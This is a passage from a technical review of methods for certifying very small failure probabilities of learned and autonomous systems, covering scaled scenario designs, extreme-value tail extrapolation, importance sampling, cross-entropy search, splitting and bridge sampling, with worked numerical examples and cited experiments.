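
- a portfolio of 20 assets, with Weibull losses (a = 0.9)
- the dimensions of a short column under random loads, whose logarithms are Gaussian (a = 2)
- an optimisation problem with five variables and three joint constraints, with Gaussian noise (a = 2).

They ran each setting 100 times and estimated the violation probabilities from 10⁴/ε fresh samples. The scaled designs met the target in all three problems, but they were slightly more conservative than ordinary scenario designs and had slightly worse objective values. In the third problem at ε = 10⁻⁵, the ordinary method found no solution in any of the 100 runs, each limited to one hour, while the scaled method found one in every run.

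These tests used much milder scaling than the example with s = √2. The exponent sᵃ was 1.1 or 1.2, so at ε = 10⁻⁵ the number of scenarios fell by a factor of at most 6.8. For the third problem, it fell from 1.9 million to about 280,000. The tests don't show that a thousandfold reduction would be safe.

### What "sufficiently small" means

The theorem behind the scaled method applies only in the limit as ε approaches zero. For any positive δ, the violation probability is below ε^(1−δ) with confidence 1−β once ε is small enough, but the theorem gives no threshold for ε. This bound is also larger than ε. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, for example, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Choi and colleagues consider the difference negligible in practice because δ can be as close to zero as desired.

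The supplier with Gaussian demand is simple enough to check exactly. A Gaussian tail is only approximately exp(−r²/2), and scaling by √2 magnifies the error. If demand exceeds a capacity with probability 10⁻³, it exceeds the scaled capacity with probability 6.2 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the target of 10⁻⁶. With β = 0.05, the final design should miss its target at most 5% of the time. The next table shows how often it misses.

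| Target ε | Misses with the explicit rule | Misses with the exact scenario condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.5% | 31% |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.3% | 37% |

At 10⁻⁶, the explicit rule keeps the design within its stated confidence only because it requires more scenarios than the exact condition does. At 10⁻¹², those extra scenarios are too few. The problem gets worse as ε shrinks, which is consistent with the theorem because it compares only the logarithms of V and ε.

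An error in the tail index has a larger effect. If the supplier assumes a = 2 but demand really has an exponential tail, scaling by √2 reduces the chance of a shortage from 10⁻³ to only 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, 57 times the target. The method doesn't apply to power-law tails. If demand exceeds r with probability r⁻², scaling by √2 only halves the chance of a shortage, however small that chance already is.

### Scaling up a design from 1,000 samples

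Deo and Murthy also multiply a design by a constant, but they start from a failure rate high enough to estimate from the sample. In their transport example, a planner has 1,000 observations of demand at 30 distribution centres. Optimising directly against such a small sample falls well short of strict targets, so they first solve the problem at a violation rate of 20%, where there are plenty of violations to learn from, and then scale up the whole solution by a factor t.

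Their theory supports this because, as ε shrinks, the best design keeps the same proportions and only grows in size. The table compares the two methods and gives their true violation rates, which Deo and Murthy could estimate because they had chosen the distribution themselves.

| Demand | Method | True violation rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | Sample only, target 10⁻⁵ | 3.0% | 153 |
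| Light-tailed | Scaled up, t = 1.5 | 2.0% | 151 |
| Light-tailed | Scaled up, t = 2.9 | 0.001% | 292 |
| Heavy-tailed | Sample only, target 10⁻⁵ | 0.4% | 791 |
| Heavy-tailed | Scaled up, t = 15.9 | 0.07% | 701 |
| Heavy-tailed | Scaled up, t = 34.2 | 0.009% | 1,511 |

With heavy-tailed demand, the scaled design was cheaper and about six times safer than the best design from direct optimisation. In both cases, the scaled designs had violation rates far below 1/n and were close to the cheapest possible for their level of safety.

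However, a planner with only the 1,000 observations wouldn't know what violation rate a particular t achieves. For light-tailed demand, the limiting formula gives a rate of 0.2ᵗ for a factor t. At t = 2.9 that is 0.9%, roughly 900 times the true rate. The error was on the safe side here, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

Deo and Murthy write that no method can give a high-confidence guarantee below 1/n without much stronger assumptions about the distribution. They suggest that the planner set a budget and look for the safest design within it, instead of looking for the cheapest design that meets a target. Their method does this well, and a planner who must spend a fixed amount anyway may not need a certificate, but a regulator who has to decide whether a system meets a target of 10⁻⁶ still needs one.

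### Bounded and discrete scores

All these methods need a score that measures how close each case came to failure. Many neural systems have one, such as the distance from an obstacle or the size of a prediction error. The score can be bounded, because the generalized Pareto family includes tails with a maximum. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) uses this property for networks that approximate a continuous function. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, the error of such a network has a finite maximum, and the paper estimates both that maximum and the chance of errors close to it.

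For a classifier, the prediction sets from an extrapolated threshold can depend on how the user defines the score, even when the network and the data are the same. A score defined as one minus the probability of the correct class can't exceed 1. If the upper confidence limit for the extreme quantile reaches 1, the prediction set contains every class and the guarantee is vacuous. Taking minus the logarithm of the same probability gives a score with no upper limit and a different fitted tail. Ordinary conformal prediction would return the same sets for both scores, because it uses only their order.

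Discrete scores are harder to extrapolate than continuous ones. A record of passes and failures has no tail to fit, and a judge model that rates answers from 1 to 5 produces only a few distinct values. Even some unbounded counts, such as those with a Poisson or geometric distribution, don't approach the generalized Pareto form. Researchers can sometimes replace a pass-or-fail result with a continuous score, such as the probability that a language model assigns to a harmful output.

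The decision-scaled approach has stricter requirements. Its random inputs must have a density that extends without limit in the directions it covers, which excludes pixel values between 0 and 255 and words from a fixed vocabulary. Like ordinary scenario programs, it also needs convex constraints, so it doesn't apply to network training.

### Several causes of failure, and failures without warning

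A fitted tail describes the causes that produced the large scores in the sample. Suppose gusts cause most of the drone's landing errors, and the fitted tail gives a one in a million chance that a gust pushes it off the pad. Suppose also that a camera fault sends it 50 metres off course once in 20,000 landings. A sample of 1,000 landings has a 95% chance of containing no camera fault. Without a fault in the sample, the fit would look good, but the true failure rate would be about 50 times the estimate.

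A heavy tail eventually dominates a lighter one, so a high enough threshold would reveal the more dangerous cause. But with 1,000 landings, no usable threshold is that high. Similarly, Choi and colleagues' proofs cover several safety requirements at once only if all of them scale in the same way as the random inputs grow. A steering error that grows steadily with the wind may not scale in the same way as a vision system that fails suddenly in fog.

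Some failures have no milder form. A network may read every ordinary road sign correctly but misread one with a particular sticker on it. Its scores on clean signs then give no information about how it reads signs with the sticker. The same problem appears in the proof of the sample-size floor, where a perfect system and a faulty one produce the same record. A tail assumption gets below the floor by ruling out the faulty system in advance.

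*Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) proves a similar limit for learned models that are more accurate where training data are plentiful than where they are scarce, which describes most methods in use. When the data contain no extreme events, these estimators can miss the tail's contribution, and random variation in the sample doesn't remove the error. Engelke and colleagues report that AI weather models generalise less well than physical models to record-breaking events. They attribute such problems to the flexibility of neural networks, which are built on almost no assumptions about how the data arise and can therefore behave arbitrarily where there are no data. The errors of such a model on ordinary days may be a poor guide to its errors on a day more extreme than any it has seen.

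Tail assumptions are most believable when the score is a physical quantity, a single mechanism produces the large values, and the extrapolation goes only slightly beyond the data. A tester can check whether the estimated shape stays the same as the threshold rises, or fit the tail to part of the data and see whether it predicts the largest scores in the rest. Neither check can test the fit far beyond the data. To confirm an extrapolated rate of 10⁻⁶ directly, at β = 0.05, the tester would need three million cases without a failure, which the extrapolation was meant to make unnecessary.

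## How rare-event simulation estimates small probabilities

Tail extrapolation uses an existing sample to estimate the probability of more extreme cases. A tester with a simulator can instead produce the rare cases on purpose. For the delivery drone, the tester can simulate a violent gust at touchdown, see whether the drone misses the pad, and then correct the estimated failure probability for how unlikely such a gust is.

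Unlike the earlier bounds, rare-event simulation requires the tester to control which cases to run and to know how likely each case is in the distribution of interest. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes this setting, in which the system's internal logic may be unknown, but the input distribution is known and the tester can change it. These methods can need far fewer cases because the sample-size floor applies to testers who only draw cases from the real distribution and record the results. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on the simulator and its input distribution. If the wind model is too mild, the estimate may be very precise but wrong.

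Rare-event simulation usually estimates the violation probability V, whereas the earlier methods give an upper bound on V with confidence 1−β. None of the experiments described below produced such a bound. An estimate can be far too low, with no warning sign, if the chosen cases miss a whole kind of failure.

### The importance-sampling estimator

Let p(x) be the probability density of case x in the real distribution, and let I(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws n cases from a different distribution q, the *proposal distribution*, under which failures are common. Each failure then counts in proportion to its *importance weight*, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimate is

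V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ).

If a gust is a thousand times as likely under the proposal as in reality, a failure in that gust counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average because the q in the weight cancels:

∫ I(x) (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = V.

This holds as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failure that can happen in reality. The proposal also determines the variance,

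Var(V̂) = (E_q[w(x)² I(x)] − V²)/n,

where E_q is the average over draws from the proposal. For rare failures, the useful measure is the relative error, which is the standard error divided by V. In plain sampling, q equals p and every weight is 1, so the relative error is √((1−V)/(nV)). Bringing it down to 10% takes about 100/V cases, compared with the 3/V needed to certify a rate at β = 0.05.

The ideal proposal is q(x) = I(x)p(x)/V, which draws only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight then equals V, so a single draw gives V exactly. Nobody can use this proposal because it requires knowing V in advance, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. Practical methods try to approximate it.

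### A worked example

Suppose the system fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 4.75, which has a probability V of about 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling needs about 100 million draws to estimate V with a relative error of 10%. If the draws come instead from a normal proposal centred at 4.75, with the same standard deviation, half of them are failures of the system. Each draw has a weight w, the ratio of the original density to the proposal density, which is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 4.75 and about 10⁻⁷ at 5.75. If I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average of w²I is e^(4.75²) times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 9.5, or about 6.4V². The variance of the estimate from n draws is therefore about 5.4V²/n, so about 540 draws are enough for the same 10% relative error.

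The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, a proposal centred at the new threshold of 6.0 needs about 690 draws, compared with 100 billion for plain sampling.

The next table shows what happens in the 10⁻⁶ example when the tester centres the proposal elsewhere.

| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Draws needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.0001% | 100 million |
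| 3 | 4% | 3,500 |
| 4.75 | 50% | 540 |
| 7 | 99% | 6,400 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 400 million |

Nearly every draw from a proposal centred at 10 is a failure, but this proposal needs four times as many draws as plain sampling. Under the original distribution, 99.6% of failures lie between 4.75 and 5.75, where the proposal puts only about one draw in 94,000. Most samples of a practical size contain no draws from that range and give an estimate that is far too low. The tester therefore has to find the likely failures, not just a large number of them.

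### The cross-entropy method

For a neural system, the tester doesn't know in advance where the likely failures are. The cross-entropy method searches for them in rounds:

1. Choose a family of distributions, such as normals with an adjustable centre, and start with the real distribution.
2. Draw a batch of cases, run the system on them, and score how close each one came to failure.
3. Select the most dangerous 1% of the batch, or all the failures if there are more.
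4. Fit the family to the selected cases, using their importance weights, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, draw a fresh sample from the fitted distribution and calculate the estimate.

Step 4 selects the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal. In the normal example, with large batches, the centre would move from 0 to 2.67 and then to 4.94, where the tester again needs about 540 draws.

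O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to highway driving, simulating six cars on about 2 km of a Californian interstate. The system under test drove one car, and networks trained to imitate human drivers drove the other five. The random inputs were the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, plus 404 weights that varied how the other drivers behaved. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

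For a driving system that used laser sensors, 1.3 million plain runs put the probability of the rarest event at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 100,000 runs, the cross-entropy estimate was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling. But learning the proposal had already taken 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a relative error of about 37%, lower than the 45% that the cross-entropy method achieved.

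The method did better on a camera-based system, where it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs to learn the proposal. Under the learned proposals, other cars boxed in the test car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. The researchers kept the proposals close to the real distribution to prevent unstable weights and unrealistic drivers, but this probably limited the improvement over plain sampling.

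For some networks, the tester can calculate where the likely failures are. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, consider Gaussian inputs and networks with piecewise linear output, including the common ReLU networks. An optimiser finds the most likely failing input, and the tester draws samples from a Gaussian centred there. If failures occur in several directions, the optimiser repeats the search outside the region covered by earlier points, and the tester samples from a mixture of Gaussians centred at the points found. Bai and colleagues prove that the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows only polynomially with the failure threshold, whereas plain sampling needs exponentially more. Their method requires access to the network's weights, while the cross-entropy method needs only scores.

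### Learning from weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. Each episode was recorded only as a pass or a fail, with no score for how close a successful episode had come to failure. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely to learn a proposal distribution from its own failures.

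Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker and failed more often, to train a network that predicts the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x. This approach assumes that the finished agent still fails in similar ways. The predictor must rank the starting conditions well and get their relative risks roughly right, but it doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right.

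The tester can choose the starting conditions but not the random events that follow, so no proposal distribution can make the variance zero. The best one is proportional to p(x)√f(x). To sample from it, the tester draws starting conditions from the real distribution p(x) and keeps each with probability √f(x). Running the predictor takes little compute, so the tester can reject thousands of starting conditions for every one they simulate.

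| Agent | Episodes to find one failure, plain sampling | Using the predictor | Episodes to estimate the failure rate, plain sampling | Using the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, and those for estimation are the number of episodes after which 95% of estimates fell within a factor of three of the true rate. The predictor sped up finding a failure much more than estimating the failure rate, because a search needs only one failure, while an estimate has to represent all failures in roughly the right proportions.

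The output is an unbiased estimate. Uesato and colleagues measured its accuracy by repeating the test many times and comparing the results with a very large plain sample. A tester without that comparison would not know the factor of three. Running 15,000 ordinary episodes without a fall would give a holdout bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at β = 0.05, about 22 times the humanoid's actual failure rate.

The estimates also helped the tester choose between agents. In plain testing, 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid never fell, so the tester could not rank them. With the predictor, the tester could select a version more than three times as reliable as one chosen by plain testing.

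### Splitting

*Splitting* doesn't need a proposal distribution. It estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If S is a score and failure means S ≥ L, the tester sets intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = L and uses

P(S ≥ L) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_(K−1)).

The tester starts with ordinary draws, keeps those that reach the first level, and copies them to restore the sample to its original size. The tester then makes random changes to each copy and undoes any change that takes it back below the level. The share of the new sample that reaches the next level is the next factor. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes that the version that sets its levels during the run is also called subset simulation.

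In the normal example, the six levels are at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, and the probability of reaching each one from the level before is 0.1. With N draws at a level, the squared relative error of that level's estimated probability is 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N. The six squared errors add up to 54/N, so a 10% relative error requires 5,400 draws per level, or 32,400 in total. That is 60 times as many as the best importance sampling needs, but about 1/3,000 as many as plain sampling needs. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, the same relative error requires nine levels and 72,900 draws.

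These figures assume that the draws at each level are independent. In practice the copies start out identical, and it can take many random changes to make them different enough. If each copy needs 1,000 changes, the 32,400 draws become about 27 million runs of the system, about a quarter of what plain sampling needs. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, the saving would still be more than a thousandfold.

### Splitting for image classifiers

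In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used splitting to estimate how often small changes to an input make a network fail. They set each level so that a tenth of the current sample reached it, and generally used 10,000 cases and up to 2,000 random changes per copy.

The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had defined 500 safety properties for it, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172 and for none of the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed failures for eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

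The image classifiers were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. The largest network had about two million weights. For each test image, Webb and colleagues changed all the pixels at random within fixed limits and estimated the probability that the predicted class would change. Where failures were common enough for plain sampling, its estimates closely matched those from splitting. On CIFAR-100, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared with about an hour for plain sampling.

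The output is an estimate, which is unbiased only if the random changes mix the copies perfectly. Webb and colleagues found that too few changes could bias the result, especially for rarer failures. If a network cannot fail, splitting never reaches the last level, so they stopped once the estimate fell below a chosen probability and reported zero. In one experiment this cut-off was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, far too small for plain sampling to check.

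Any failure the simulation finds is real, but it can miss failures and return zero. The share of images with a result of zero is therefore an upper limit on the share that is completely robust, and may overstate it. The probabilities also refer to uniform random noise around one image, which differs from the distribution of images a deployed classifier would see.

### Rockets and racing cars

Splitting gives a case just below a level no more weight than one far below it. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels with a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, so the sampler can follow the gradient of the safety score towards failure. Between stages, a second network reshapes the samples so that neighbouring distributions overlap more, which makes the ratios between them easier to estimate.

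Sinha and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of simulator runs for each, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table gives root-mean-square relative errors over ten trials, converted from the squared errors they report. For the racing systems, these errors include only random variation.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
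| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing system 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing system 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The rockets had to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad, and 100 random numbers described the wind gusts during each flight. Engineers wanted to know whether either design failed less than once in 100,000 landings. Bridge sampling showed with confidence that both designs missed this target, while plain sampling showed this only for Rocket 2.

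In the mountain car task, a neural controller drives an underpowered car up a hill. Other researchers had formally verified the controller for cars that start at rest, but it occasionally failed when the car had a tiny random starting speed. These failures lie in a thin, irregular region that is hard to explore with random changes, so splitting did worse than plain sampling.

The racing systems were neural networks that drove from images, and a score below 150 counted as a failure. Their average scores were almost equal, at 903 and 899, but the system that averaged 903 failed more than twice as often. Each reference rate came from 2 million plain runs, which implies only about 50 and 19 failures, so the reference rates are also uncertain.

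Bridge sampling also produces an estimate. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for calculating the estimate's error from a single run, but it holds only for large, well-mixed samples.

### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Long simulations are a problem for importance sampling because a run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If the proposal doubles the probability of the outcome sampled at each of 100 steps, the run's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Small differences between runs can then make their weights differ by many orders of magnitude.

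Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced this problem by having the simulated cars around the test vehicle drive naturally most of the time, so that most of the weights are 1. A neural network determines when one of these cars should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward designed to reduce the variance of the final estimate.

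Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because almost all the training data came from moments when no crash was possible. Feng and colleagues removed those moments and joined the rest together, which cut 99.78% of the time steps in the basic highway test.

A crash happened in about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the natural highway runs and in 3.2 × 10⁻³ of the runs with adversarial traffic. The next table gives the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% above and below the estimate.

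| Test | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 |

In the track tests, a real car with open-source driving software responded to virtual traffic. The number of runs needed fell by more than in any other experiment in this section, so a few hundred were enough to estimate the physical car's crash rate. The run counts exclude the simulations used to train the traffic, but the same traffic also worked for a second simulated driving system without further training.

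The estimate's confidence interval covers random variation among the runs but not errors in the model of natural traffic. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and road layouts but left conditions such as weather to future work.

### State-dependent proposals and diffusion models

A proposal that depends on the system's current state can be useful when failures need a sequence of small pushes. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a network that reads the state at each step and outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next disturbance. For a pendulum balanced upright, the network learns to push in whichever direction the pendulum is already leaning. This one simple rule covers falls in both directions, whereas a proposal that ignored the state would have to describe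 whole sequences of pushes.

The goal of training is to match the real distribution of failures, but the tester starts with hardly any failures to learn from. Delecki and colleagues therefore count near misses partly as failures during training, but count only real failures in the final estimate. On four simulated systems, their failure estimates were more accurate than those from plain sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods.

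Other researchers use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which turn random noise into realistic examples. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains one to produce sequences of disturbances that make a system fail. Unlike a single Gaussian, a diffusion model can represent several very different kinds of failure at once.

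*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method on traffic scenarios with random sensor errors. The diffusion model produced failures more often in all but one scenario. Compared with failures from plain simulation, its failures had a coverage score of 0.80 and missed a few rare cases with unusual steering after a collision.

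This method produces a collection of failures, not an estimate of V or an upper bound on V. To calculate importance weights, the tester also needs to know how likely the diffusion model was to produce each case, which takes a lot of computation.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) makes the link to importance sampling explicit. The method takes a model of ordinary cases and multiplies the probability of each case by an exponential function of its danger score. The paper proves that this makes failures more common whenever they score higher than other cases. The method is designed for failures that require two rare events together, such as an input that occurs once in 1,000 runs and a response that occurs in one of every 1,000 runs with that input.

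DiffTilt's main purpose is to find failures. To estimate V from its output, the tester would have to divide out the exponential factor and multiply by that factor's average over ordinary cases. If a few very dangerous cases dominate the average, estimating it is also a rare-event problem.

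## When a rare-event estimate can serve as a guarantee

An estimate of one failure in a million isn't enough to certify a target of one in a million, especially if the proposal distribution may have missed one kind of failure.

### A missed failure region

In the earlier example, the system failed when a standard normal variable exceeded 4.75. Suppose it also fails below −4.75, which raises V to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who knows only about the upper failures still centres the proposal at 4.75. After 540 draws, the estimate will almost certainly be near 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of about 10%. With 54,000 draws, the apparent error falls to 1%, but the estimate is still half the true value.

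The estimator is still unbiased. A draw from this proposal falls below −4.75 with probability about 10⁻²¹, and its weight is then at least 5 × 10¹⁴. If one of the 540 draws landed there, the tester would estimate the probability as almost a trillion. The average estimate over all possible samples equals the true probability only because it includes these nearly impossible samples.

Arief and colleagues prove that this problem is general in the two-sided normal case. As failures become rarer, the estimate approaches the probability of the side that the proposal covers, and the measured error stays small. The missed side can also be the more likely side. If the lower failures start at −3.8, the true probability is about 72 times the estimate.

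Automatic searches can make the same mistake. In a two-dimensional test with two failure regions, a cross-entropy search limited to a single Gaussian found only one of them. Its estimate was about half the true probability, although its reported relative error was usually below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. A cross-entropy search with two Gaussians did well, but a tester doesn't usually know how many regions there are. When failures lay everywhere outside a five-dimensional sphere, even mixtures of 25 to 75 Gaussians gave estimates that were too low.

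### A limit on the importance weights

A tester can turn the results into a guarantee by assuming a limit on the weights. Let W be the largest importance weight that any failure can have, and let u be the probability that a draw from the proposal fails. Because V is the average of the weights over draws that fail, counting all other draws as zero, it is at most W × u. If n draws produce no failure, the holdout argument gives u ≤ ln(1/β)/n, approximately, with confidence 1−β. Therefore

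V ≤ W ln(1/β)/n.

Suppose engineers know that a delivery drone can miss its pad only in strong wind, which affects one landing in 1,000. They simulate only landings in strong wind, so every weight is 10⁻³. After 3,000 simulated landings without a miss, they can certify a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.05. Plain sampling would take three million landings.

The thousandfold saving comes entirely from the assumption that the drone can fail only in strong wind, which limits V to at most 10⁻³ without any simulation. For any proposal, assuming that failures occur only where the weight is at most W limits V to at most W, because those cases have a total real probability of at most W. The test only has to reduce the drone's limit from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. If a camera fault also makes the drone miss once in 20,000 calm landings, the true rate is about 50 times the certified one, and no number of simulations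 in strong wind will reveal the fault.

A good proposal usually produces many failures, so the formula for zero observed failures doesn't apply. Each draw contributes between 0 and W, so the tester can instead use an inequality for the average of a bounded quantity, such as the empirical Bernstein bound, which adds a margin based on the observed variance and W.

A common precaution is to mix some of the original distribution into the proposal. If a share λ of the draws comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 1/λ, even in a region the rest of the proposal misses. However, the tester still finds failures in that region only through the λn ordinary draws. With λ = 1/2, finding a lower failure in the normal example with 95% probability would take about six million draws, twice as many as plain sampling.

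The table compares four proposals for the two-sided example, using 540 draws and β = 0.05. The true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶.

| Proposal | Largest weight of any failure | Typical estimate | Upper limit on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 1 | 0 | 0.55% |
| Centred at 4.75 | unlimited | 10⁻⁶ | none |
| Half original, half centred at 4.75 | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1% |
| Half centred at 4.75, half at −4.75 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

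The limit in the third row uses only the 270 ordinary draws. The last row gives a useful guarantee only if the tester knows that every failure lies beyond 4.75 in one direction or the other.

### Networks with a known structure

For piecewise linear networks with Gaussian inputs, the search by Bai and colleagues can establish where all failures lie. Each likely failing input it finds, called a *dominating point*, covers all failures on the far side of a plane through that point. The search stops when no failing input remains outside the covered areas, which proves it has missed none.

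This proof also provides the limit W. Suppose the search finds r dominating points and the nearest is D standard deviations from the centre of the input distribution. If the proposal is an equal mixture of Gaussians centred at these points, Bai and colleagues' proof implies that no failure has a weight above

W = r × e^(−D²/2).

The search also gives an upper bound on V without any sampling. Every failure lies beyond at least one of r planes, and the probability that an input falls beyond a given plane is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the distance to that plane. The sum of these probabilities is the bound, which sampling can then tighten.

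Bai and colleagues tried the method on a classifier of telescope images with ten input features and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. They added Gaussian noise to one correctly classified image and estimated the probability that the predicted class would change. The search found 217 dominating points. If all were at least five standard deviations away, W would be about 8 × 10⁻⁴, and V could be at most 6 × 10⁻⁵ even before sampling.

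The search solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit in the network adds a variable that records whether the unit is on or off. The program grows in proportion to the number of units, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially. The tester must also be able to define the failure from the network's output, so the method can't search for failures that depend on unknown behaviour elsewhere in the system.

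### Deep-PrAE

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, extended the search to systems whose internal logic is unknown. Their method, Deep-PrAE, overestimates the failure region on purpose and then calculates the probability of the larger region:

1. Run the system on cases from any rare-event sampler and label each one safe or failed.
2. Use the safe cases to identify other cases that must also be safe.
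3. Train a small neural classifier to separate safe cases from failures, and adjust its threshold until it calls a case safe only if step 2 has shown that it is.
4. Find all the dominating points of the remaining region.
5. Sample from Gaussians centred at those points and estimate the region's probability.

Step 2 requires the failures to be *monotone*, meaning that if a case fails, every case at least as extreme in all its inputs must fail too. If a case is safe, all milder cases are therefore safe too. This assumption rules out the hidden fault used in the proof of the sample-size floor.

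The tester could skip the classifier and use the region from step 2 directly, but that region's boundary has many corners. In the driving experiment below, this simpler version had 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for Deep-PrAE, and took four times as long to find them.

The driving experiment simulated a car following a human-driven one for 60 seconds. Fifteen Gaussian random numbers described how the human driver accelerated and braked. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Deep-PrAE gave upper and lower bounds. The estimates from splitting and a single-Gaussian cross-entropy search were probably too low, because better-equipped samplers gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues calculate that checking a crash rate of 10⁻⁸ would take about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. The car under test followed a standard formula for keeping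 its distance, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work on a neural driving system.

The bounds can be fairly tight when the assumption holds. For a ten-step random walk, they were at most 2.5 times the true probability. They are likely to be looser in high dimensions. The theorem on conservatism contains an error term that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases in step 1 and d is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving this term requires more than 30,000 times as many cases.

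Monotonicity is harder to defend for neural systems. Two gusts from opposite sides can cancel out, so a drone may miss the pad in one gust but land safely in two. For the car, Arief and colleagues support the assumption by plotting pairs of inputs from five of the 15 inputs, and they describe the task as close to monotone. They acknowledge that the method has no guarantee when the assumption fails.

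Even under monotonicity, the reported figure is an estimate that is too high on average. The theorem shows that the number of draws needed to avoid underestimating V grows slowly as V shrinks, but it doesn't give that number for a particular β. A tester can make up for this by adding an empirical Bernstein margin. Step 5 only evaluates the classifier, so extra draws to reduce the margin require no further runs of the system.

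### Importance sampling in the three families of bounds

For a *PAC-Bayes* bound, a developer could train on cases from the proposal distribution and certify a rate of ε/W under that distribution. With a KL divergence of 100 and W = 10⁻³, certifying 10⁻⁶ would take about 110,000 error-free cases instead of 114 million. But W must then bound the weights of the failures of every network the posterior might draw, and a Gaussian posterior can draw any network, including one that crashes the drone in calm weather.

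*Scenario optimization* is better suited to importance sampling, because the designer can sometimes rule out bad designs in advance. In *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020) first find a set of designs that includes every acceptable one. They then find a set C containing every case in which any of these designs could violate the constraint, and draw scenarios only from C. If C has a probability of at most Mε, a violation rate of at most 1/M within C is enough for a design to meet the overall target ε. The number of scenarios therefore depends on M but not on ε.

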